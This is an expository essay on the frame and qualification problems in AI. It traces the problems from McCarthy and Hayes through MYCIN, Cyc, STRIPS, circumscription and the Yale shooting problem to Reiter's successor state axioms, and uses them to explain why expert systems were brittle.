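# The frame problem and the qualification problem as explanations of why AI systems are brittle

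## What the frame problem and the qualification problem are

The frame problem and the qualification problem are two difficulties that arise in artificial intelligence (AI) when a program has to predict the effects of its actions. The frame problem is how to represent everything that an action leaves unchanged without listing it all. The qualification problem is that nobody can list in advance all the conditions an action needs to succeed. The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described both in a 1969 paper, though only the frame problem had its name by then.

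Both problems bear on an old complaint that AI systems are brittle, meaning that they perform well in the conditions their builders had in mind and fail just outside them. A program cannot complete an ordinary plan if it lacks facts about what stays the same, and it will accept a plan that fails if it lacks facts about what can go wrong. People disagree about how much of the brittleness of real systems comes from these two gaps, and about whether programs that learn from data, instead of reasoning from sentences that people wrote for them, still face the same difficulties.

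### Situations, fluents and results

McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a program that decides what to do by formal proof. The program stores sentences about the world in a formal language, looks for a strategy, and acts once it has proved from those sentences that the strategy will achieve its goal.

They divided this job into a heuristic part, searching for the strategy and its proof, and an epistemological part, choosing sentences that make a proof possible. Their paper deals only with the epistemological part. To set the search aside, they imagined a "Missouri program" (its motto is "Show me"), which only checks the proof steps that a human experimenter gives it. Both problems arise for the Missouri program too, because they come from what the sentences imply, so a faster computer would not remove them.

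Their formal language relies mainly on three notions. A situation is the complete state of the universe at an instant. Nobody can describe a situation completely, so the program has only some facts about it. A fluent is a fact about the world that can change over time, such as where a cup is. Formally, it is a function that takes a situation and returns a value. For example, raining(x, s) is true if it is raining at place x in situation s, and time(s) is the time in situation s. Finally, result(p, a, s) is the situation that results when person p carries out action a in situation s.

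With these one can write laws about actions. An early example in the paper concerns a safe. With its variables spelled out, it comes to this:

at(p, safe, s) ∧ has(p, key, s) ∧ fits(key, safe) → open(safe, result(p, unlock(safe, key), s))

The law means that if, in situation s, person p is at the safe and has a key that fits it, then the safe is open in the situation that results when p unlocks it with the key. The conditions on the left of the arrow are about s, but the conclusion gives only one fact about the situation after the action. The law does not determine whether p still has the key or is still at the safe in that later situation.

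### The telephone call

This hardly matters until a plan has two steps. Suppose a person p wants to talk to a person q, and plans to look q up in the telephone book and then dial. McCarthy and Hayes wrote down seven premises that seem to be enough. Five are facts about the starting situation, s0: p has a telephone book, q's number is in the book, q is at home, p has a certain object, and that object is a telephone. The other two are laws. Anyone who has the book and looks up a person in it then knows that person's number. Anyone who has a telephone and dials the number of a person who is at home is then in conversation with that person.

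Let s1 be the situation after p has looked up q's number. The lookup law applies in s0, where p has the book and q is in it, so in s1 p's idea of the number is correct. The proof next needs the dialling law, which applies in s1 only if q is at home and p has a telephone in that situation. The premises establish both facts only for s0, and none of them implies that either still holds after the lookup. The proof stops here because the seven premises don't rule out that looking up a number makes the telephone vanish or sends q out of the house.

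McCarthy and Hayes repaired the proof by adding to the lookup law the conclusions that q is still where q was before the lookup and that p still has everything p had. They called these additions "quite ad hoc". The additions are also not strictly true, since q may leave during the lookup.

A sentence of this kind, which states that a given action leaves a given fluent unchanged, is a frame axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives a smaller example in which even the effects of the program's own earlier actions can get lost. Object A is red and in the house. One rule gives an object's new colour after painting, and another gives its new position after moving. Someone paints A blue and then moves it to the garden. The two rules imply that A is in the garden, but not that it is blue, because they don't rule out that the move changed its colour. Two frame axioms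 supply the missing information by stating that moving an object doesn't change its colour and painting it doesn't change its position.

### Counting the frame axioms

Two extra sentences are no burden, but the number grows quickly. McCarthy and Hayes observed that with n actions and m fluents, one might have to write down mn frame axioms, one for each action-fluent pair. For 50 actions and 200 fluents, that is up to 10,000 axioms.

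The true figure would be a little lower because every useful action changes something. If each of the 50 actions changed three fluents, the changes would take 150 sentences and the non-changes 9,850. Adding one fluent, such as whether the window is open, may require 50 new frame axioms, and adding one action may require 200. Nearly all of the sentences would state facts so obvious that no person would think to mention them.

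In its original sense, the frame problem is how to get the benefit of these sentences without writing them. The name comes from a remedy in the same paper, which is to attach a number of fluents to a "frame", describe each action by the fluents it changes, and presume that the rest stay the same. Philosophers later used the name for the wider question of how a mind finds what is relevant to the matter at hand.

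A designer working on a toy world with a fixed set of actions and fluents could write all ten thousand frame axioms. Some would be false as written, because actions have indirect effects. For example, a robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard also moves the spoon lying in the cup. *Ramification and Causality* (Thielscher, 1997) explains that such effects follow from general laws about how parts of the world depend on one another and do not appear in the description of the action. The ramification problem is how to represent these effects.

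### What could spoil the call

The repaired telephone proof still rests on its two laws, and both are false if taken literally. McCarthy and Hayes listed seven ways the call could fail. Five affect the lookup: the page with q's number may be missing from the book, the caller may be blind, someone may have deliberately inked out the number, the telephone company may have printed it wrongly, or q may have acquired the telephone too recently to be listed. The other two affect the dialling: the telephone system may be out of order, or q may suddenly be incapacitated.

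A designer can add a condition to the law for each of these difficulties. But one can always think of more, and McCarthy and Hayes concluded that excluding them one at a time was impractical. They described the problem as "the impossibility of naming every conceivable thing that may go wrong", and held that AI would need some formalism to deal with it. They sketched one that used an operator meaning "normally", but warned that it might prove useless.

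The two gaps lead to opposite errors. A program that lacks a frame axiom cannot prove that a good plan will work, while one that lacks a condition about torn pages can prove that a plan will work when it will fail. Adding the condition is not a simple fix, because the program must prove every added condition before it can conclude that a plan will work. For example, it would have to prove that nobody has inked out the entry before it could plan a telephone call.

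Thielscher, in *The Qualification Problem*, illustrates the problem with the field's standard example, a driver who starts a car without checking for a potato in the tail pipe. If a clear tail pipe were an ordinary precondition, the driver would have to inspect it before every journey. Even an inspection would not guarantee that the pipe was clear, since it could become blocked while the driver walks round to the front door and sits down. Thielscher therefore considers it rational to ignore the possibility of a potato, as long as the driver is ready to consider it when the engine fails to start.

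### The boat and the name

McCarthy (1977) named this second obstacle the "qualification problem" in *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*. His example was the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, in which both groups must cross a river by boat. People solving the puzzle assume that a boat can carry people across a river, but a law stating this needs qualifications. Ginsberg and Smith, in *Reasoning About Action II*, quote the one McCarthy chose, that no passing hawk may drop a cow turd squarely on the exhaust stack of a diesel boat and that there must be no "other event that no-one has previously thought of". Even a designer who lists the hawk as a qualification cannot list events that nobody has thought of.

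Three years later, McCarthy used a rowboat instead in *Circumscription*. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. One can keep adding requirements until the law is almost impossible to apply, and people will still think of more. A circumstance that stops an action from having its normal effect, such as a leak in the boat, can be called a disqualifier.

The 1977 paper also suggests that the frame problem may be a special case of the qualification problem, so that a good solution to the qualification problem might solve both. McCarthy and Hayes had hinted at this in 1969 by remarking that "normally" might handle many of the cases for which they had introduced frames. There is good reason to think so, because frame axioms have exceptions too. Moving an object doesn't change its colour unless, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, the object lands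 in a pot of paint. A caller still has the telephone after looking up a number, unless a thief takes it meanwhile. Each of the 10,000 frame axioms would need its own list of exceptions, and each list would be at least as hard to finish as the one for the boat.

However, the suggestion explains why frame axioms have exceptions better than it explains why there are so many axioms. In an artificial world without surprises, where every frame axiom held exactly, there would be no qualification problem, but the designer would still have to write 10,000 sentences.

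### Three readings of "no finite list"

The claim that no finite list of preconditions is enough can mean several things, and it matters which, because they call for different remedies.

The qualification problem can mean that the list of conditions for an action is too long to write. A car needs fuel, a connected battery, intact wiring, a clear tail pipe and many other things before it will start. On this reading a complete list exists, and writing it is only a matter of labour. More staff would help, and so would a compact notation that covers many conditions in one sentence. Ginsberg and Smith point out that even once the list is written, the program has to check it each time it considers the action, which may be computationally intractable.

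The qualification problem can also mean that the list of conditions is never complete, because someone can always name another disqualifier. Even if the number of disqualifiers is finite, the designer has no way of knowing that the list includes them all. The designer can close the list with a catch-all condition, "and nothing else prevents it". McCarthy granted that such a law is empty if taken literally, because it means only that a tool works unless it does not. He still thought it useful because it suggests forming a plan to use the tool. The program still needs some way of deciding that the catch-all condition holds.

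McCarthy rejected probabilities as a solution, for a reason that seems right as far as it goes. People who hear the puzzle picture an ordinary river and an ordinary boat before they consider a sea monster at all, let alone how likely one is. Nobody can assign a probability to an event they haven't thought of.

The third possible meaning is that some disqualifiers cannot be expressed in a vocabulary fixed in advance. McCarthy (2006), in *The Philosophy of AI and the AI of Philosophy*, illustrates this with the blocks world, a toy domain in which a program stacks blocks. The formula On(x, y) means that block x is on block y, and the language has no way to express that one block is partly on another. A designer may foresee that a block with half its base in the air will topple, but cannot write this exception without changing the language. McCarthy thought that formal theories in general, including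 those of physics, have the same limitation. In his view, a person decides which phenomena to take into account before constructing a theory, and must construct another if that choice proves too narrow. Humans have no outside designer to do this for them, so they must take in new phenomena by themselves. McCarthy held that a human-level AI system would need the same ability.

A remedy for one of these difficulties may not help with the others. Ginsberg and Smith acknowledge this. They work on writing down and checking the conditions, and set aside those that a system's language cannot describe. Thielscher objects that several authors, including Ginsberg and Smith, have narrowed the term "qualification problem" to preconditions that follow from general constraints, such as the constraint that two blocks cannot occupy the same place. A program has to prove that those preconditions hold before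 it acts, whereas McCarthy's problem was about conditions that a sensible agent assumes without proof. Winslett (1988) stayed closer to McCarthy's problem by asking when it is reasonable to assume that an action will succeed.

### Monotonicity

Ideally, a rule could contain an "unless": the boat will carry people across the river unless something is wrong with it. Classical logic, the logic of mathematical proof, cannot express such a rule if the exceptions are open-ended, because it is monotonic. This means that if a sentence q follows from a collection of sentences A, it also follows from any larger collection B that includes all of A. Each step in a proof from A relies on sentences in A, axioms of logic or earlier steps, so the same proof works from B. New information can therefore never remove a conclusion, as it would have to when an exception to an "unless" rule is discovered.

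In classical logic, adding a fact never removes a conclusion. This suits mathematics, but in reasoning about actions it leaves the designer with a choice between two bad laws. The first has no exceptions, such as "boats carry people across rivers." If the program then learns that a particular boat leaks and that leaking boats do not get across, it keeps the old conclusion, adds the new one, and contradicts itself. Thielscher describes the same problem for a robot that stacks blocks. An axiom gives the exact conditions under which the robot can move a block. If those conditions hold and the block still does not move, perhaps because it is stuck to the table, the observation contradicts the axiom.

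Suppose instead that the law includes the condition that nothing is wrong with the boat. This removes the contradiction, but the program must now prove the condition before it can use the law. The absence of any sentence about a leak does not prove that there is no leak, so the program cannot conclude that the boat leaves the bank.

People who hear the puzzle instead assume that the boat is sound, because nothing suggests otherwise. If the speaker then adds that the boat leaks and that there is a bridge upstream, they easily drop the standard solution, even though, as McCarthy noted, the new facts don't contradict the original wording. Reasoning in which a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion is called non-monotonic. McCarthy proposed to formalise it with circumscription, a rule for conjecturing that the only things with a property (such as being a disqualifier) are those that must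 have it given the known facts.

The same property of classical logic is an obstacle to solving the frame problem. The natural replacement for 10,000 frame axioms is a single default assumption, the law of inertia, under which a fluent keeps its value unless something changes it. This "unless" also has exceptions, and the pot of paint is one of them. A designer who knew every way each fluent could change could list them in ordinary classical sentences. But no designer knows that much in an open world, where nobody has fixed the relevant objects, events and exceptions in advance.

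## How far the two problems explain brittle expert systems

Expert systems were working programs, so they offer a better test of whether the frame and qualification problems make real software brittle than paper puzzles like the telephone call and the rowboat. An expert system applies rules that its builders collected from specialists in a narrow field. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) argued that such programs often performed impressively within their fields but were "brittle". By this he meant that they were difficult to extend beyond the scope their designers first had in mind and usually did not recognise their own limitations.

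McCarthy had also described the frame and qualification problems, but the main example in his 1984 paper only partly supports the view that the paper traces brittleness to them.

### MYCIN and the cholera patient

The program MYCIN advised physicians on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. It asked for the patient's name, sex and age, then for suspected organisms, sites of infection, symptoms and laboratory results, and recommended a course of antibiotics. Each of its rules specified an action to carry out when a pattern matched the facts in its database. On the kinds of cases it was designed for, MYCIN scored better than practising physicians and about as well as experts in bacterial diseases.

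Even so, MYCIN had not gone into regular use. McCarthy asked experts whether it would be appropriate to sell it to doctors for their microcomputers, and their answers correspond roughly to the two halves of his definition. Some would have accepted it if someone kept its database current. Legionnaires' disease was not understood until after MYCIN was finished, and a user who entered a new bacterium got only the message "unrecognized response". Others thought the program was nowhere near usable because it gave no warning when a case was outside its competence.

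McCarthy used cholera to illustrate the missing warning. If the user tells MYCIN that the patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of fluid loss long before then.

### Sorting the failures

The frame problem cannot explain this failure, because MYCIN never predicted the effects of a treatment. Its rules led straight from facts about the patient to a treatment, and the doctors who supplied the rules had already considered the effects. MYCIN could do without plans because its field was narrow. McCarthy described a case in which this would no longer be enough. If an antibiotic were useful only in patients without a fever, the program might have to plan to bring the fever down, check that it had gone, and then give the drug. That plan, with its several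 steps, would have the same gap as the telephone call example.

The qualification problem fits the cholera case a little better. Strictly, the case contains no disqualifier, because nothing stops the tetracycline from killing the bacteria. If the intended effect is widened to "the patient recovers", fluid loss becomes a disqualifier, though an odd one. The qualification problem concerns exceptions that nobody can finish listing, whereas a physician asked what could go wrong would mention fluid loss first.

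MYCIN's designers could not have added this exception without first extending the program's vocabulary. Its variables could stand for bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not for doctors, hospitals, illness or death, so no rule could state that a patient might die during treatment. The blocks world has the same limitation, since the designer must change the language before writing the exception. Legionnaires' disease was easier to accommodate because MYCIN already had a category for bacteria and an update could add another bacterium, whereas death would have required a new category and some way of representing events in time.

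McCarthy himself classed the cholera case under a different problem, that of representing concurrent events. The formalisms he knew of described an event by the new situation that results from it. In the cholera case, the drug is killing the bacteria while the damaged intestines are losing fluid, and the patient's life depends on which process finishes first. He called the lack of a convenient formalism for concurrent events "a major unsolved problem of AI".

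Some of MYCIN's other limits have nothing to do with exceptions. The program could not estimate when a patient would be ready to go home, or answer a question about what would happen if the doctor gave penicillin. In *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (1987) described another limit, on the inferences such systems can make. By definition, a sealed container with no living bacteria inside is sterile. A system built from rules like MYCIN's can apply this definition only to particular bacteria, one at a time, so even with a perfect list of exceptions to every rule, it could not work out that heating a sealed container will sterilise it.

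None of the failures McCarthy reported in MYCIN is therefore a clean example of either problem.

### Where the link comes from

In his 1984 paper, McCarthy blamed a lack of common sense and did not name the qualification problem. He came close to it when he discussed the rule that birds can fly, observing that penguins and ostriches are exceptions, that people may find more, and that the exceptions can have their own exceptions. But he used this to illustrate non-monotonic reasoning and did not connect it to any of MYCIN's errors.

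Three years later, in the 1987 paper, McCarthy connected both problems to program design by naming them as obstacles to generality. One symptom of lacking generality was that a small addition to the idea of a program often meant rewriting it completely, which is the first half of brittleness. The frame problem contributes directly because, if people may keep adding actions and features, the description of an action "is never completed". The qualification problem has a similar effect on the conditions of each rule, and McCarthy's example was a bird with its feet encased in concrete. He reported that whenever he tentatively settled on some axioms, he could think of situations in which they did not apply.

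Later accounts are simpler than this history. Gryz (2013), in *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, describes a single sequence in which early programs succeeded in small domains, open-ended tasks then showed the need for common-sense knowledge, and the effort to formalise reasoning with that knowledge ran into the frame problem. Gryz says that diagnosing infections needed no knowledge from outside its domain. The cholera patient seems to be a counterexample, unless the physician is treated as part of the system. McCarthy partly accepted that view. In the discussion after his lecture, he replied that the physician was supposed to supply the common sense, and that it was not clear whether MYCIN needed any of its own.

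*Concepts of Logical AI* helps to explain why the two problems are so hard to find in MYCIN. McCarthy uses the program as an example of a bounded setting, in which a person decides what to take into account before anyone constructs the formal theory. Much of the reasoning within such bounds can be monotonic. MYCIN's designers kept both problems out by fixing in advance what existed and what mattered, but the problems return when someone tries to extend the system beyond those limits. The two problems therefore explain the difficulty of extending expert systems better than they explain the tetracycline example.

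### A rule that keeps gaining exceptions

A much clearer qualification failure appears in the founding paper of Cyc, a project to give computers common-sense knowledge. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) first quoted McCarthy's definition of "brittle" and then imagined an expert typing a medical rule into an ordinary expert-system tool. Under this rule, if the doctor asks "Do you have x?" and the patient answers yes, the patient has x.

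The rule works in many cases, but the builders then trace some wrong diagnoses to patients who lied, for instance about insanity in the family. They add a clause, "unless the patient might lie about x", and now have to list the things people lie about. They can easily overlook some, and the list goes out of date as new diseases and social attitudes appear. Asking a question is an action that normally gives the doctor the truth, so a lie is a disqualifier. Lenat and colleagues were describing the qualification problem, though they did not use the term.

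Their example also bears on the second half of brittleness, because the rule doesn't record the assumptions it depends on, so the program has nothing to check when one fails. Lenat and colleagues argued that the rule seemed sensible to its builders only because they already understood doctors, patients and interviews. For the program, the rule might as well have been "if F083(A, B, C) = D, then F002(B, C) holds."

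Lenat and colleagues proposed deriving the exceptions from general knowledge. Cyc would store the fact that an interview is a kind of questioning, which is a kind of communication and also involves memory. Communication works only if the recipient can understand the message and the speaker wants to convey it, and memory has to be accurate. The program would collect these constraints, negate each one, and offer the results as exceptions to the medical rule. The worked example gives six exceptions, including that the patient misunderstood the question, did not want to answer truthfully, or misremembered. A fuller knowledge base would give more, such as a deaf patient whose silence the doctor takes for "I don't know". They accepted that no description of a real action is complete, but expected further exceptions to become less and less likely.

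### What a finite list leaves uncovered

Whether an incomplete list of exceptions is good enough depends on how the probability of failure is spread over all the exceptions. Suppose 1,000 independent exceptions can each make an action fail with probability 0.0001. The chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5%. If the designer lists 100 of them, and the program checks for and handles those, the chance of failure falls by less than one percentage point, to 1 − 0.9999^900, or about 8.6%.

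Suppose instead that the i-th most common disqualifier has probability 0.05/i. The first occurs once in 20 attempts, the second once in 40, and the thousandth once in 20,000. The expected number of disqualifiers per attempt is 0.05 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1000), or about 0.37. Listing the 100 most common reduces this to about 0.11 and lowers the chance of failure from about 31% to 11%. The same amount of work now removes more than two-thirds of the expected disqualifiers, compared with a tenth before. Listing the next 100 would remove only about another 0.03.

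Even if each disqualifier is less likely than the one before, the unlisted ones can still add up to a large remainder. If the same pattern ran on to a millionth disqualifier, and the designer had listed the first 100, an average of about 0.46 unlisted disqualifiers would still occur per attempt, although each would occur less than once in 2,000 attempts. The designer cannot tell from the list whether the remainder is small or large. Finding out requires a record of actual failures, from which statisticians can estimate the total probability of cases nobody has yet seen.

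### Writing the missing knowledge down

Cyc was an attempt to have people write down enough of the everyday knowledge an AI system needs. Douglas Lenat left a professorship at Stanford to start it in 1984. According to Gryz, the original plan was to enter about 100 million assertions by hand, with as many as 30 people working at one time. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) reported a person-century of effort, roughly 100,000 concepts and about a million handcrafted axioms. Typical entries were that you have to be awake to eat, and that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts.

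Lenat thought the exact number of assertions unimportant, because one general statement can replace many specific ones. Cyc covered about a thousand occupations. The team wrote a thousand entries like "surgeons are doctors", plus a single assertion that two professions are normally independent unless one is a specialisation of the other. This saved them from writing another million entries like "surgeons are rarely masons". The law of inertia similarly replaces a table of frame axioms with one default.

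It was harder to avoid listing exceptions. The assertion about hearts, for example, is wrong during heart surgery. Lenat's team first gave each assertion a numerical degree of certainty, but found this unmanageable with dozens of people making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. They then treated assertions as true by default and placed each one in one or more contexts, each with its own assumptions. One context assumed that the people involved were more or less healthy, sane, sighted and not babies, that there was adequate light, "and so on". The phrase "and so on" shows that the open-ended list of exceptions to a rule had become an open-ended list of assumptions behind a context.

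In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), Lenat spoke of "the doneness of Cyc" as a company called Lucid brought it to market. Cycorp, the company behind Cyc, offers it to businesses for uses such as hospital operations and supply chains. Liu's *Cyc*, an essay written as an obituary for the project, estimates that it took 2,000 person-years and 200 million dollars to produce 30 million rules, and concludes that Cyc failed to reach intellectual maturity. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025) reports that work on Cyc continues, but that restricted access has kept an open community from forming around it and that the open-source version contains only a small fraction of the knowledge base.

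This record is poor evidence about the qualification problem in particular. *Commonsense Reasoning, Commonsense Knowledge, and The SP Theory of Intelligence* (2016) quotes a complaint by Davis and Marcus that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc's contents, capacities and limitations. Without one, an outsider cannot tell whether unlisted exceptions, slow inference or something else held Cyc back. In 1995 Lenat asked how far a user would get with something simpler that lacked common-sense knowledge, and Chaudhri and colleagues consider the question still open. They also credit neural networks, automated agents and knowledge graphs with much of the progress on tasks Lenat had in mind, including machine translation and grammar correction, so on those tasks, at least, users have got a long way without Cyc.

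### Elaboration tolerance

McCarthy's later work shifted attention from completing the list to how hard it is to extend. He attempted a first systematic treatment in a draft, *Notes on Elaboration Tolerance and Reifying Contexts* (1988). *Elaboration Tolerance* (McCarthy, 2003) defines a formalism as elaboration tolerant to the extent that people can conveniently modify a set of facts written in it to take account of new phenomena or changed circumstances. Ideally, someone adds a sentence and leaves the rest alone. McCarthy called the alternative, in which a programmer has to find and change the right piece of existing code, "education by brain surgery".

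His test case was again the missionaries and cannibals. Three of each must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. The textbook method describes each state by the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the first bank, so the starting state is 331 and the goal is 000. There are only 32 such states, and a student's program can search them and find a solution that takes eleven crossings.

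This program has no trouble with the frame problem because it computes the number of missionaries on the far bank as three minus the number on the near one. McCarthy pointed out that the subtraction relies on a law of conservation of missionaries. The program can't represent anyone arriving, leaving or turning into something else. This design keeps the program simple but also makes it brittle. Adding that three missionaries can convert a lone cannibal takes one more sentence in English, but it makes the program's subtraction wrong, and the designer has to rebuild the state description. If someone adds that there is one oar on each bank and that two people need both oars to cross, the program's three numbers can't represent the oars. Even a change to four missionaries and four cannibals means replacing certain 3s by hand.

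The oars add a precondition to the action of crossing. McCarthy made tolerance of added preconditions a criterion for a good solution to the qualification problem, and he related tolerance of added effects to the ramification problem in the same way. This links brittleness to the qualification problem far more directly than anything in the 1984 paper. His own formalisms did not meet this standard. He collected about 20 variants of the puzzle and wrote that he did not know how to formalise it so that it would tolerate most of them. His goal, which he described as "not achieved", was a logical language as tolerant as English combined with the background knowledge of its speakers. Chaudhri and colleagues still include elaboration tolerance among the criteria for judging a body of formal knowledge.

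Elaboration tolerance addresses only the first half of McCarthy's definition of brittleness. It makes a program easy to correct once somebody mentions the oars, but if nobody does, the program will plan a crossing without them.

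## The logicians' answer to the frame problem

Logicians worked on the frame problem, in its original sense, for more than two decades, and many now regard it as solved. Their case is strong, but it depends on the designer having a complete list of everything each action changes.

### Listing only the changes

The "frame" that McCarthy and Hayes proposed in 1969 worked like an assignment statement in a programming language. The statement location(p) := y gives one variable a new value and leaves every other variable unchanged, without the programmer writing anything about the others.

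The planning program STRIPS applied the same idea to a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. In *STRIPS*, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) tried to improve on Cordell Green's system, which planned by proving theorems and needed explicit frame axioms. One of Green's axioms was that objects stay where they are when the robot moves. If a plan depended on the position of a box, the system might have to prove after every move that the box was still there.

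A STRIPS action has a name, a precondition and two lists of effects. The delete list contains facts that may no longer be true after the action, and the add list contains facts that the action makes true. When the robot goes from a to b, STRIPS deletes "the robot is at a", adds "the robot is at b", and keeps the rest of its description of the world.

Nilsson and Fikes achieved this by taking the updating out of logic. Their theorem prover worked within only one description of the world at a time, and what they called an "extra-logical mechanism" produced the next description. This caused trouble with inferred facts. If box B1 is at a and box B2 is beside it, the program can infer that the boxes are next to each other and store that fact. When the robot pushes B1 away, the delete list includes B1's old position but not the stored inference. Nilsson and Fikes therefore required every inferred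 fact to carry a record of the basic facts it depended on, so that the program could check whether those basic facts were still in the description.

The lists also can't represent effects that depend on circumstances. Dropping a vase breaks it only if it is fragile, and taking a cup out of a cupboard moves a spoon only if the spoon is in the cup. With fixed lists, the designer has to write a separate action for each case.

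*Formalization of STRIPS in Situation Calculus* (McCarthy, 1985) showed that a single logical sentence could describe the updating. After an action whose precondition holds, a fact is in the database if and only if the action added it, or it was already there and the action did not delete it. But this sentence describes the database, which can differ from the world. McCarthy reported the logician Vladimir Lifschitz's observation that adding a true sentence to a working STRIPS system can later make the system inconsistent, because the sentence may stay in the database after it has become false. McCarthy considered this a defect of any system that updates its facts by means other than deduction.

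### Inertia as a default

Other researchers wanted to express persistence within logic. *Circumscription As A Solution to the Frame Problem* (1985) gives the law of inertia as "Generally, things remain as they were". To make "generally" precise, McCarthy used a predicate, ab, for abnormal cases. In the notation used so far, but leaving out the person who acts, his law is:

holds(f, s) ∧ ¬ab(f, a, s) → holds(f, result(a, s))

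A single rule covers every action and every fluent: if fluent f holds in situation s, it still holds after action a, unless a is abnormal with respect to f in s. The designer then marks the exceptions, for example that going to sleep is abnormal with respect to being awake.

Circumscription then lets the program assume that there are no more abnormalities than the known facts require. A history specifies which fluents hold in each situation and which cases are abnormal. Among the histories consistent with the axioms, a history is minimal if no other lacks some of its abnormalities without adding new ones. The program may conclude whatever is true in every minimal history. If someone moves a red block, for example, a history in which the move also changes the block's colour is not minimal, because it contains an unnecessary abnormality.

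This was not enough for the blocks world McCarthy hoped it would handle, in which a program can both move and paint blocks. According to Lifschitz's *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, McCarthy's axioms allowed minimal histories in which things changed that should have stayed the same. A much simpler example showed what was wrong.

### The Yale shooting problem

Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, who were both at Yale University, wrote four axioms about a person and a gun:

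1. The person is alive in the initial situation, s0.
2. After anyone loads the gun, it is loaded.
3. If the gun is loaded and someone shoots, the person is dead afterwards, and the shooting is abnormal with respect to being alive.
4. The law of inertia holds.

Someone loads the gun, waits, and shoots. The axioms give waiting no effects, so the gun should still be loaded when the shot comes, and the person should die. But there are two minimal histories:

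| Situation | Expected history | Unexpected history |
|---|---|---|
| s0, at the start | alive | alive |
| s1, after loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| s2, after waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
| s3, after shooting | dead | alive |
| The only abnormality | shooting ends "alive" | waiting ends "loaded" |

In the unexpected history, the gun becomes unloaded during the wait. This is an abnormality, but it prevents the other one, because shooting with an unloaded gun does not kill the person. Every history must have at least one of the two, because the shot is abnormal by the third axiom if the gun is still loaded in s2, and the wait was abnormal if it is not. Each of these two histories has exactly one abnormality and cannot lose it without gaining the other. The program may conclude only what is true in both histories, so it can conclude only that the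 person is alive or dead after the shot.

Researchers already knew that two default rules could conflict, but this example had only one. Hanks and McDermott traced the conflict to the order in which the program applies the rule. Working forwards from s0, the program assumes that waiting leaves the gun loaded, and deduces that the shot is abnormal. Working backwards from s3, it assumes that the person survives the shot, and deduces that the gun was not loaded and therefore that the wait was abnormal. Circumscription does not rank one order above the other.

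Hanks and McDermott got the same result when they translated their axioms into two other non-monotonic logics, and again when they replaced the situation calculus (the language of situations and results) with a different way of representing time. The result was serious because researchers had long assumed that the frame problem was a practical problem these logics would solve.

### Preferring later changes

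One repair used the direction of time. Yoav Shoham proposed preferring the histories in which abnormalities happen as late as possible. This rules out the unexpected history, because its abnormality occurs during the wait, while the expected history's occurs only at the shot. Lifschitz revised circumscription so that a designer could state such a preference, and Kautz, in *The Logic of Persistence*, generalised circumscription in another way for the same purpose.

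Hanks and McDermott objected that if several years passed between the wait and the shot, it would be reasonable to assume that the gun was no longer loaded. They also objected that the conclusions now depended entirely on the preference for late changes. Circumscription had been attractive because it was a simple addition to logic that would suit any problem, but here somebody first had to decide which conclusions were right and then find an axiom that produced them.

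A preference for late changes also fails when a program has to explain something that has already happened. *Temporal Projection and Explanation* describes a "murder mystery" in which nobody knows whether the gun was loaded at the start. Someone fires it at Fred and then waits, after which Fred is dead. The obvious conclusion is that the gun was loaded. But a program that puts changes as late as possible would conclude that the gun was empty and that Fred survived the shot, then died for no reason during the wait.

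### Deriving the successor state axiom

Other researchers, including Andrew Haas, Lenhart Schubert and Raymond Reiter, avoided choosing between histories by generating the missing axioms mechanically from the list of effects. Reiter published the best-known version in 1991, calling it "a simple solution (sometimes)" in the title. *Actions* (Brachman and Levesque, 2005) derives it in three steps.

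The designer first collects all the ways in which actions can affect a fluent. For the fluent "x has colour c", there are two. Painting x in colour c makes it true, and painting x in some other colour makes it false. In general, let P(a, s) be the condition under which action a makes fluent F true in situation s, and let N(a, s) be the condition under which a makes F false:

P(a, s) → F(result(a, s))

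N(a, s) → ¬F(result(a, s))

The second step is to assume that these conditions cover every way in which F can change. This is the completeness assumption, and it adds two sentences:

¬F(s) ∧ F(result(a, s)) → P(a, s)

F(s) ∧ ¬F(result(a, s)) → N(a, s)

If an object has gained a colour, then someone has painted it that colour, and if it has lost a colour, someone has painted it a different one. Logicians call these explanation closure axioms, because they limit the possible explanations of a change. They also work as frame axioms. The second is equivalent to F(s) ∧ ¬N(a, s) → F(result(a, s)), which means that F persists through every action that does not make it false. Since a stands for any action, this one sentence replaces the separate frame axioms for each action.

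The last step requires that no action can make F both true and false, and that actions with different names are different actions, so that the program can prove that moving is not painting. The four sentences are then equivalent to a single one, the successor state axiom for F:

F(result(a, s)) ↔ P(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬N(a, s))

A fluent holds after an action if and only if the action made it true, or it held before and the action did not make it false. For the example of painting and moving, the two axioms are:

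colour(x, c, result(a, s)) ↔ a = paint(x, c) ∨ (colour(x, c, s) ∧ ¬∃d(a = paint(x, d) ∧ d ≠ c))

position(x, p, result(a, s)) ↔ a = move(x, p) ∨ (position(x, p, s) ∧ ¬∃q(a = move(x, q) ∧ q ≠ p))

Object A is red and in the house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. After the painting, A is blue by the first half of the colour axiom, and it is no longer red, because someone has painted it a different colour. It is still in the house, because painting does not move it. After the move, A is in the garden by the first half of the position axiom. It is still blue, because it was blue before and nobody has painted it since. We could not derive this last conclusion from the two original rules.

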